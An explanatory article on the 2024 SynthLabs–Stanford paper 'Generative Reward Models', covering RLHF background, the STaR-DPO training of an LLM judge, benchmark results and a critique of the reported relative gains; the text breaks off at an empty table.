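# The 2024 Paper "Generative Reward Models" by SynthLabs and Stanford

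## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*Generative Reward Models*, by Mahan, Phung and colleagues, is a machine-learning preprint from October 2024. Six of the nine authors worked at the startup SynthLabs, two at Stanford University, and Rafael Rafailov at both. The paper addresses the step in chatbot training where a program has to predict which of two answers people will like better. Normally a "reward model" does this by giving each answer a number. Mahan and colleagues instead train a language model to read both answers, often write out some reasoning, and then name the better one. They claim that this model roughly matches an ordinary reward model on data resembling its training data, and beats it by 10 to 45% on unfamiliar data.

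SynthLabs had been publicly known for about eight months by then. Metz (2024), in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work*, reported that it began as a project inside EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research lab. Its founders were Louis Castricato and Nathan Lile, who had worked on that project and co-wrote the paper, and Francis deSouza, a former chief executive of the biotechnology company Illumina. Seed money came from M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company declined to give the amount. Stewart and Dixit (2024), explaining M12's decision in *Why We Invested In Synth Labs*, named collecting good human feedback as the main difficulty and AI-generated feedback as part of the answer, which is more or less the agenda of the October paper. That same month, SynthLabs described itself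 in a joint announcement with EleutherAI as a "post-training AI research lab". Post-training covers what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text from a huge corpus.

### How human feedback trains a model

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn such a model into a usable assistant, usually in three stages.

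Developers first collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. This is supervised fine-tuning.

Next they have the fine-tuned model write two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. The prompts, answer pairs and labels together are the preference data. To build the reward model, developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model, put one extra linear layer on top, and train the result to output a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. But people supplied only comparisons, so something has to connect comparisons to scores. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

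p(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the person preferred the second.

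The last stage trains the assistant, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points.

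*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why the penalty matters. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto single high-scoring answers. A reward model's accuracy outside its training data therefore limits how far anyone can safely optimize the policy, and Mahan and colleagues wanted to improve that accuracy.

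### Language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces at least some of them with preference labels generated by AI. In the version that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written list of principles, called a "constitution", to pick the more harmless of two answers.

LLM-as-a-judge is a closely related method. It prompts an off-the-shelf large language model (LLM) to compare two answers to a question, with no further training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared such judges' verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of crowd users. Strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

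According to Mahan and colleagues, score-based reward models do well on familiar data but generalize poorly to new data, while untrained judges are more robust but may not match what actual users prefer.

Other research shows that the complaint about poor generalization does hold for some reward models. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested a reward model built on the small LLaMA-7B using RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The model picked the better answer in 55% of the reasoning comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. On the chat comparisons it scored 20%, far below chance.

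Results from larger models support the complaint about untrained judges but fit less well with the complaint about reward models. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) list RewardBench scores of 75.4% for Llama 3 70B as an untrained judge, 84.3% for GPT-4, and 88.8% for a score-based reward model that Nvidia had built on Llama 3 70B. Nvidia's model beat both judges even though its training data came from a different collection, HelpSteer2. Poor generalization therefore looks common among score-based models, and probably worse in small ones, but not universal. Mahan and colleagues ran their own comparisons on a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is also a weaker judge than the "strong" models behind the 80% figure.

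"Generative Reward Models" proposes combining the two approaches by taking a language model that can already judge and training it on preference data until its judgments match the labels. The resulting model is meant to keep the language model's breadth while learning the preferences of the people it stands in for.

### Two borrowed tools

Training a judge that reasons requires examples of good reasoning, but preference data records only which answer won. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addressed the same problem with question-answering data. Its Self-Taught Reasoner has a model write a rationale and an answer for every question, discards the rationales that led to wrong answers, trains the original model on the rest, and repeats the loop with the improved model. Questions that the model keeps failing would contribute nothing, so the method adds a step called "rationalization,"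 which gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads there, and trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, a 6-billion-parameter model trained like this scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as often improving accuracy while making calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

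The other tool is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, both authors of the 2024 paper, had helped to invent. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The best possible policy under the RLHF objective, drift penalty included, has a known formula, and solving that formula for the reward gives

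r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the policy and π_ref the model it started from. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left is an ordinary loss on pairs: raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, and push hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

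Mahan and colleagues argue that better reward models are still worth building, even though DPO can train a policy without a separate one. They say that DPO on a fixed set of pairs appears to do worse than methods in which the policy keeps producing new answers, which a judge must then evaluate. They point to Meta's Llama 3 models, whose developers combined DPO with separate reward models. In their own method, they also use DPO to train the judge itself.

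### Similar work in 2024, and a shared name

Several groups had much the same idea that summer. *Generative Verifiers*, a Google DeepMind paper from August (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), describes GenRM, a language model trained to check solutions to reasoning problems, mostly mathematical ones. It reads one solution at a time, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability it gives "Yes" is the score. Another version writes out a step-by-step check first. When this version chose among several solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school math problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

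Zhang and colleagues decided against relying on STaR's filter alone to get their training rationales. With only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time, so poor reasoning often survives. If a judge can settle 50 of 100 cases and guesses on the other 50, about 25 of the guesses pass the filter, and a third of the surviving rationales are there by luck. With five options, as in CommonsenseQA, it would be one in six. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by showing a correct reference solution to the model that wrote the rationales. The same objection applies to Mahan and colleagues, because a comparison of two answers also has only two possible verdicts, but for much of ordinary chat no reference solution exists.

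*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024), also from August, kept the numerical score. Its model writes a critique of an answer, and an added scoring layer then reads the answer and the critique and outputs a number. The model first learned to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. Its own critiques then replaced those before the scoring layer was used. On RewardBench, the method beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion.

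Wang and colleagues used no preference labels. They had a language model alter an instruction slightly and write a good answer to the altered version, which makes a bad answer to the original. Pairing it with an ordinary answer to the original gave them a pair whose better answer was known. They sampled 15 judgments for each pair, kept one correct judgment if there were any, trained the model on the judgments they kept, and repeated the process. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B's score on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%.

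Mahan and colleagues describe all of this work as concurrent and say theirs differs in three ways: the judge learns from rationales it generated itself, no stronger model acts as teacher, and the judge gives its verdict as ordinary text, without an added scoring layer. The distinction is fair for Zhang and colleagues, who use reference solutions, and for Ankner and colleagues, who use a large teacher and an extra layer. It is much weaker for Wang and colleagues, whose judge also has no scoring layer and learns from its own filtered reasoning after a first round of judgments from a different model, Mixtral. Mahan and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and describe Wang and colleagues' synthetic pairs as complementary to their approach. They still differ in training on existing preference datasets and in having one variant that learns from the judge's failed rationales as well as the successful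 ones.

The name GenRM has several meanings in this literature. In *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it refers to the DeepMind verifier. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study from SynthLabs and Stanford, uses it for any reward model that generates its verdict as text. Mahan and colleagues use it both for their whole framework and for one variant within it. From here on, "generative reward model" is the general term. GenRM means only Mahan and colleagues' variant that outputs a verdict directly, and CoT-GenRM means their variant that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, first.

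## How does the method turn a language model into a reward model?

Mahan and colleagues describe their method as unifying RLHF and RLAIF. It takes the AI judge from RLAIF and the training on labeled preferences from RLHF. The judge starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and training changes only which text it tends to produce.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested starting from a prompted language model and refining it on human preference data. Mahan and colleagues add training on the judge's own written reasoning.

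### Two formats for a verdict

Both variants use a prompt adapted from MT-Bench. It contains the conversation, two answers labeled A and B, and criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It also includes an instruction to disregard the answers' order and length. Mahan and colleagues removed the option to declare a tie, so the verdict is always A or B.

GenRM immediately outputs a letter, "A" or "B". A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GenRM uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the step where it outputs the letter. If "A" gets 0.72 and "B" gets 0.24, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a 75% preference for A.

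CoT-GenRM writes a rationale before the letter. The rationale is sampled, so a second run on the same comparison can produce different reasoning and a different verdict. Mahan and colleagues therefore sample up to 32 verdicts and take a majority vote. The share of votes also serves as a probability, so 24 out of 32 votes for A gives 75%. If each rationale is 200 tokens long, 32 of them require 6,400 generated tokens, while GenRM needs only one.

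### Four ways to train the judge

In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user writes "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The untrained judge goes through the criteria one by one and picks B for its greater detail. A judge trained with STaR-DPO picks A, which Mahan and colleagues count as correct, because B names three species and the user asked for two.

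Those outputs came from two judges that had finished training. To see how training works, suppose instead that one judge produced both rationales, and that this comparison is in the training data with the label A.

The simplest recipe trains GenRM on the verdict token alone. With x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for the answers, I for the correct letter and π for the judge's probabilities, the loss on one comparison is

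loss = −log π(I | x, y1, y2)

If A is the better response and the judge gives "A" a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.20. At 90%, the loss is 0.11. This training is ordinary classification, and it gives the judge no information about why A is better.

Post-rationalization supplies the missing reasoning by giving away the answer. A language model reads the comparison together with an instruction to explain why A is better than B, and writes a rationale r. (One formula in the paper leaves the correct verdict out of this model's input, but the printed prompt includes it.) The judge then learns to produce both the rationale and the verdict from the comparison alone:

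loss = −log π(r | x, y1, y2) − log π(I | x, y1, y2, r)

The rationale is far longer than the verdict, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues gave their model the correct answer as a hint only for questions it had failed. Mahan and colleagues make post-rationalization a separate training method, and the model that writes the explanations may be stronger than the judge. The weakness of post-rationalization is that the explaining model never has to work out which answer is better. If the label had been B, it would presumably have praised B's extra detail.

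In STaR-SFT, the judge writes rationales without the hint, and training uses only those that end in the labeled verdict, with the same loss as above. In the ocean example, the method keeps the rationale that counts the species and discards the one that goes through the criteria. The discarded rationale mistakenly favors detail that the user had not requested, and nothing in the loss makes that mistake less likely.

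In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only on its correct solutions to grade-school math problems. Its incorrect solutions also became more probable, and stayed almost as probable as the correct ones.

STaR-DPO keeps the failed rationale and uses it as a negative example. It pairs a rationale and verdict that were right (r_w, I_w) with a rationale and verdict that were wrong (r_l, I_l) on the same comparison, and applies the DPO loss:

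loss = −log sigmoid( β log [π(r_w, I_w | x, y1, y2) / π_ref(r_w, I_w | x, y1, y2)] − β log [π(r_l, I_l | x, y1, y2) / π_ref(r_l, I_l | x, y1, y2)] )

Here π_ref is a frozen earlier copy of the judge, and Mahan and colleagues set β to 1. At the start the judge and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the species-counting rationale and halves that of the other, the difference inside the sigmoid becomes ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

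The loss depends only on the ratio, however, so it would also be 0.22 if the good rationale became half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely. Pang and colleagues found that plain DPO made their model's correct solutions less probable. Its accuracy after one round was 61.8%, below the 65.2% from imitating correct solutions. Adding a term that rewards the probability of the correct solution raised accuracy to 73.1%. Mahan and colleagues modeled STaR-DPO on this work, but their loss has no such term. STaR-DPO still beat STaR-SFT in their experiments, possibly because their β was ten times larger than Pang and colleagues' β, and a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

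The signs in these formulas differ from those printed in the paper. The paper's general STaR loss has two minus signs, which cancel, and its STaR-DPO loss lacks the leading minus. Minimizing the STaR loss as printed would make correct rationales less likely, and minimizing the STaR-DPO loss as printed would favor the wrong rationale in each pair. Both are almost certainly typos, since the trained judges did improve.

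Mahan and colleagues do not give the number of rationales they sampled per comparison, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to repeat the work. They write that they sampled from each data point "one time". A single sample per comparison would rule out STaR-DPO, which needs a right and a wrong verdict on the same comparison, so they probably mean one round of several samples.

Sampling more rationales makes it much more likely that the set includes both right and wrong verdicts. If each rationale has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, two samples include both kinds 42% of the time, and eight samples do so 94% of the time. Pang and colleagues drew 30 samples per problem and built 10 pairs from them.

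A comparison yields no training pair if the judge gets it wrong in every sample, no matter how many are drawn. Pang and colleagues could fill that gap with human-written solutions from their math dataset. A preference dataset with only labels has no equivalent, so STaR-DPO learns most from comparisons that the judge gets right in some samples and wrong in others.

### The training loop

Mahan and colleagues split each training dataset into three equal parts, one for each round. In the first round, the untrained judge writes rationales for the first part and trains on the results. In each later round, the improved judge writes new rationales for the next part and trains only on those. UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 comparisons of answers to general instructions, provides at most roughly 20,000 comparisons per round. The judge makes three passes over each round's UltraFeedback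 data but only one over data from UltraInteract, a collection focused on math, code and logic, which keeps the number of training steps roughly equal.

Each round of the original STaR uses the same questions and restarts training from the original model to avoid overfitting. Mahan and colleagues instead continue training the latest judge and use new comparisons each round. The judge therefore always learns from reasoning it could currently produce, about comparisons it has not trained on. However, it never retries a comparison it failed in round one, even if it could judge that comparison correctly by round three.

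### From a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and the judge only compares. Mahan and colleagues close the gap with a reference answer, y_ref, which can be a human-written answer to the same prompt or a sample from the model that the policy started as. Some RLHF systems already subtract the reference answer's score from the policy's score, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only differences between scores. If p is the probability that the policy's answer y beats y_ref, then Bradley-Terry makes p the sigmoid of that difference. Solving for the difference gives

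r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = log( p / (1 − p) )

The right-hand side depends only on p, which the judge can supply. An answer that wins 16 of 32 votes against the reference gets a reward of 0. With 24 votes, p is 0.75 and the reward is ln 3, about 1.10. With 31 votes the reward is 3.43, and with all 32 it is infinite, so anyone who uses vote counts this way has to cap the reward or smooth the counts. For instance, adding half a vote to each side changes a count of 32 to 0 into 32.5 to 0.5, which gives a reward of 4.17. Mahan and colleagues give no rule for unanimous votes.

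No finite KL penalty can outweigh an infinite reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem in DPO. If one answer always wins, the best policy gives the other a probability of zero. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, avoids this by maximizing p itself. Going from 24 votes to 32 then adds 0.25 to the reward. Mahan and colleagues also cite two works for an alternative in which the judge picks winners among the policy's answers and the policy learns from those choices. One is *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which builds on IPO, and the other is on Nash learning.

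It is also unclear whether the vote share measures how often people would prefer an answer, which is what p stands for in the Bradley-Terry formula. GenRM's loss does train the judge to match that frequency. If 75% of the labels on some kind of comparison favor A, the loss is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 75%.

Filtering for correct verdicts makes the judge more confident than the labels justify. Suppose 75% of the labels on a set of comparisons favor A. The judge starts at 50%, and in each round it learns to exactly reproduce the rationales whose verdicts match their labels. In the first round, 75% of those rationales favor A, so the judge moves to 75%. The share rises to 90% in the second round and 96% in the third. The odds are then 27 to 1, and the reward is 3.30 when it should be 1.10. STaR-DPO with β at 1 would do the same if each round used the previous round's judge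 as π_ref, which Mahan and colleagues do not specify. Real training would not follow these numbers exactly, but the overconfidence is consistent with the finding in *EpiCaR* that STaR worsens calibration. Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem in this example because the judge's majority verdict is still correct.

Mahan and colleagues propose these uses in policy training but do not try them. In their experiments, they train judges and measure how often the judges' verdicts match the labels.

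### Is a pairwise judge "strictly more general"?

Mahan and colleagues call their approach "strictly more general" than Bradley-Terry reward modeling, and in one sense it clearly is. A Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so the win rates for two pairs of answers can determine the win rate for a third. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each score difference is ln 3, so the difference between A and C is ln 9 and A must beat C 90% of the time. A judge that reads A and C together could give A a 60% chance of winning instead, or even prefer C.

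Preferring C to A would complete a cycle of A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can produce a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. A group of people can produce one even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, tested reward models on cyclic preferences and found that Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing. Their own model, which represents each answer by several numbers instead of one, was almost always right.

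But converting the judge's verdicts into rewards removes the cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. With B as the reference answer y_ref, A gets a reward of 1.10, B gets 0 and C gets −1.10. With C as the reference, B gets the highest reward and A the lowest. The policy receives one number per answer, as it would from a Bradley-Terry model, and the choice of y_ref determines which answer ranks first. The log-odds formula is derived from the Bradley-Terry model, so it gives a true score difference only where that model holds.

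Nash learning does preserve the cycle. It searches for a policy that no other policy beats, which for this cycle would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

How much this matters depends on how often real judges produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had untrained judges compare the outputs of three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated consistent ordering on 4 to 8% of instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23%. They attribute this partly to position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first or second, and partly to inconsistent reasoning. Many cycles are therefore probably errors by the judge. A model that cannot express cycles may lose some real human preferences, but it also filters out some of these errors.

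A pairwise judge can also have position bias, meaning that its preference depends on the order of the answers. A Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately, so swapping the two changes nothing. A pairwise judge reads them in sequence, and may contradict its own estimate by giving A a 75% chance of winning when A comes first and a 44% chance when it comes second. Munos and colleagues assume that their preference model has no such contradictions, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, models that read both answers together remain highly sensitive to order even after training on shuffled pairs.

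The model that Mahan and colleagues started from, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has this problem badly. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had the model, without further training, reason briefly and then pick an answer, once with the answers in each order. It changed its preferred answer on 40.3% of 534 comparisons from JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges, and on 19.2% of 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench. Repeating the same order on 100 of the JudgeBench comparisons changed no verdicts, so random variation was not the cause.

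Newer models do not reliably have less position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Training on labeled comparisons may well reduce position bias, but Mahan and colleagues report no test with the answers swapped. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which takes twice as much computation. If an answer wins 24 of 32 votes when it comes first but only 14 of 32 when it comes second, its average vote share is 59% and its reward drops from 1.10 to 0.38.

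## What did the experiments show, and how large were the gains on unfamiliar data?

Every judge and reward model in the experiments started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Mahan and colleagues trained one set of models on UltraFeedback and another on UltraInteract. They tested each set on held-out comparisons from its own training source (in-distribution) and on RewardBench (out-of-distribution). Random guessing would score 50%.

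The experiments used three baselines: an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model; PairRM, which also outputs scores but reads the two answers side by side; and the Llama model without further training, prompted to reason before its verdict. Judges that reasoned cast 32 votes per comparison.

### Where the labels came from

None of the training labels were human judgments. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The 61,000 pairs in the 2024 experiments probably come from a popular "binarized" version with one pair per instruction. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), each pair in that version has the answer with the highest overall score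 as the better one and a random pick from the other three as the worse one.

In-distribution accuracy on UltraFeedback measures agreement with GPT-4. To check how well GPT-4 stands in for people, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. The students could declare ties, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the students' majority 68.6% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time. GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute by that standard, but a judge that copied it perfectly would still disagree with people fairly often.

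Each pair in UltraInteract contains a correct and an incorrect attempt at a problem, and the labels record which is correct, so no person or model had to say which was preferable. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe the dataset in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. They chose math, coding and logic problems that have known solutions and that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. A judge trained on these pairs learns to spot mistakes. The abstract of *Generative Reward Models* describes labels "matching human preference judgments", but neither dataset can show that the labels match them.

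RewardBench comes closer, because people verified its labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 comparisons in four categories:

- Chat (358 comparisons) pairs good answers to open-ended requests with clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and polished answers to a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) tests whether a model prefers refusals of dangerous requests, and real answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
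- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct math solutions with faulty ones, and working code with buggy code.

### What the judges scored

The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means that the paper's text and tables contain no figure.

| Model | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench Reasoning, after UltraInteract | Rest of RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
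|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 73–74 | about 75 (inferred) | about 94 | below 50 | – |
| PairRM | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 70.8 | – |
| GenRM | 73–74 | 78.9 | – | 70.8 | – |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | – | – |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |
| Post-rationalization | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | – | – |

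Some of these numbers vary within the paper. The appendix lists STaR-DPO's final scores after UltraFeedback training as 73.6% and 82.6%, instead of 73.9% and 81.9%. The untrained judge's RewardBench total appears as both 75.2% and 77.8%. Its category scores of 76.6% and 78.0% are consistent only with the higher total, so the lower one may come from a single vote.

On UltraFeedback itself, training improved accuracy, but reasoning gave trained models no further advantage. GenRM, which outputs only a letter, did as well as STaR-DPO, which reasons first. Reasoning did help the untrained model, which scored 67.8% when it could reason first and 52.3%, barely above chance, when it had to answer with a letter alone.

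On RewardBench, STaR-DPO beat GenRM by 3 percentage points, and most of that lead came from Safety, which makes up a quarter of the total score. STaR-DPO scored 91.0% on Safety, while PairRM, the best of the models that don't reason, scored 81.8%. GenRM doesn't reason either, so it trailed STaR-DPO by at least 9.2 points on Safety, which accounts for at least 2.3 points of the overall gap. GenRM was about as good as STaR-DPO in the other three categories.

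UltraFeedback probably didn't teach STaR-DPO to judge safety. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations, and safety was not one of the four qualities GPT-4 rated. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that the binarized label must favor one over the other whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. Writing out its reasoning may instead have let the judge use what Llama 3.1 Instruct had already learned about dangerous requests.

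Training on UltraInteract produced much larger differences. On held-out UltraInteract data, STaR-DPO scored 90.2%, slightly below the score-based models at about 94%. But on RewardBench's Reasoning category it scored 87.2%, compared with 76.6% for the untrained judge and 70.8% for GenRM. GenRM had trained on math and code, yet it judged math and code from another source less accurately than the untrained judge did. STaR-DPO's lead in this category is the paper's best evidence for teaching a judge to reason. The benefit did not extend to other subjects, where STaR-DPO scored 75.0% and the untrained judge 78.0%.

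The Bradley-Terry model scored below the roughly 50% expected by chance on Reasoning, which suggests that it consistently preferred wrong answers. Writing style is one possible cause. *AceMath* (2024) notes that people wrote the correct math solutions in RewardBench while GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones, and that human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) relays a similar warning that the number of solution steps could reveal which answer is correct. In UltraInteract, language models wrote both the correct and the incorrect attempts. A reward model that had learned to favor long, machine-written solutions would then choose the wrong answer in many of RewardBench's math comparisons. Mahan and colleagues did not test for this. The same difference in style could also inflate the score of a judge that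 favors short solutions.

### What "10 to 45%" means

The percentages in the abstract are relative gains, not percentage points. The trained judge is reported to beat the untrained one by 9 to 31% on in-distribution data. The 31% gain is a rise in score from 68.8% to 90.2%, and the 9% gain is a rise from 67.8% to 73.9%.

The other ranges work the same way, if one uses the appendix's final RewardBench scores for STaR-DPO:

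| Claim in the abstract | After UltraFeedback training | After UltraInteract training |
|---|---|---|
| 9–31% over the untrained judge, in-distribution | 73.9 vs. 67.8: 6.1 points | 90.2 vs. 68.8: 21.4 points |
| 2–6% over the untrained judge, on RewardBench | 82.6 vs. 77.8: 4.8 points | 79.2 vs. 77.8: 1.4 points |
| 10–45% over Bradley-Terry, on RewardBench | 82.6 vs. about 75 (inferred): about 7.5 points | 79.2 vs. about 55 (inferred): about 25 points |

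The paper's text does not state the two Bradley-Terry totals, but the percentages imply about 75 (82.6 / 1.10) and about 55 (79.2 / 1.45).

The smallest gain, 1.4 points over the untrained judge, could easily be noise, because a score near 79% on 2,985 comparisons has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

The 45% figure is a poor guide to what a developer would gain by switching from an ordinary reward model. It comes from a comparison with a Bradley-Terry model trained only on math, code and logic, while about half of RewardBench consists of chat and safety comparisons. Developers would not normally train a general-purpose reward model on such narrow data.

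Even with that training data, a score-based model can do much better than 55%. Yuan and colleagues trained one on preference data from UltraInteract alone. It scored 95.1% on Chat, 61.1% on Chat Hard, 63.7% on Safety and 73.4% on Reasoning, an average of 73.3%. Their table lists the average as 78.0%, but that matches the scores in the row above, so the two averages seem to be swapped. Against a baseline of 73.3%, STaR-DPO's 79.2% would be a relative gain of 8%.

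The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model they had already fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct solutions and on general chat data. They also added a term to the Bradley-Terry loss that pushes the scores of correct solutions up and those of incorrect ones down. That term seems to matter, since leaving it out of a model trained on a broader mix of data lowered the model's Reasoning score from 87.0% to 77.5%. Still, their result makes it hard to attribute the below-chance score to score-based models in general.

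The 10% gain after UltraFeedback training is more informative because UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This is a real improvement of about 7.5 points, but the choice of training data can matter more than the choice between scores and generated verdicts. By mid-2024, the RewardBench leaderboard already included ArmoRM, a score-based model built on Llama 3 8B with different training data. It averaged 90.8% over the same four categories, well above STaR-DPO.

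### How much of the gain comes from voting

After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO scored 78.3%, 78.5% and 79.2% on RewardBench in its three training rounds when it used a single sample instead of 32 votes. GenRM, which generates one token without reasoning, scored 78.9%. Reasoning once was therefore about as accurate as not reasoning, and STaR-DPO led overall only with voting.

| STaR-DPO, final round | One sample | 32 votes |
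|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| UltraInteract, held out | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| RewardBench, after UltraInteract | 74.4 | 79.2 |

Voting helps on comparisons that the judge gets right more often than not. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 32 is right about 87% of the time, assuming independent samples and a coin flip for ties. At 40%, the majority is right only about 13% of the time. A gain from voting thus means that on many comparisons the judge's answers were inconsistent but more often right than wrong.

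After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO beat GenRM by 16.4 points in RewardBench's Reasoning category. Voting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since it added 4.8 points to STaR-DPO's total RewardBench score.

This extra sampling takes computation that might be better used in other ways. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a fixed amount of computation on a related task, in which a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B checks solutions to competition math problems. One is to generate many solutions and take the most common final answer. The other is to generate fewer solutions, have the verifier check each one several times, and keep the solution with the best average verdict.

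They count a check as twice the computation of a solution, so one solution with 32 checks takes as much computation as 65 solutions. Verification needed eight times as much computation as simple answer voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. Verification helped more on hard problems, where the correct answer may be rare among the solutions.

These figures don't apply directly to judging pairs of chat answers, because two good replies to a request for advice don't share a final answer that could be counted. For math problems, though, it makes sense to try generating more solutions with the same compute before using a judge with 32 votes.

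### Whose reasoning should the judge learn from?

Post-rationalization, where the model writing the rationale is given the correct verdict first, scored well on familiar data, matching STaR-DPO on both UltraFeedback and UltraInteract. But on RewardBench, which was unfamiliar data, its score fell with every round of training, from 75.8% to 69.5% when trained on UltraFeedback and from 68.6% to 58.2% when trained on UltraInteract.

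Mahan and colleagues also tried starting STaR-SFT with rationales from other models. Only the first round used the outside rationales, filtered for correct verdicts, and in later rounds the judge learned from its own. These are the RewardBench scores after training on UltraFeedback:

| Source of first-round rationales | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
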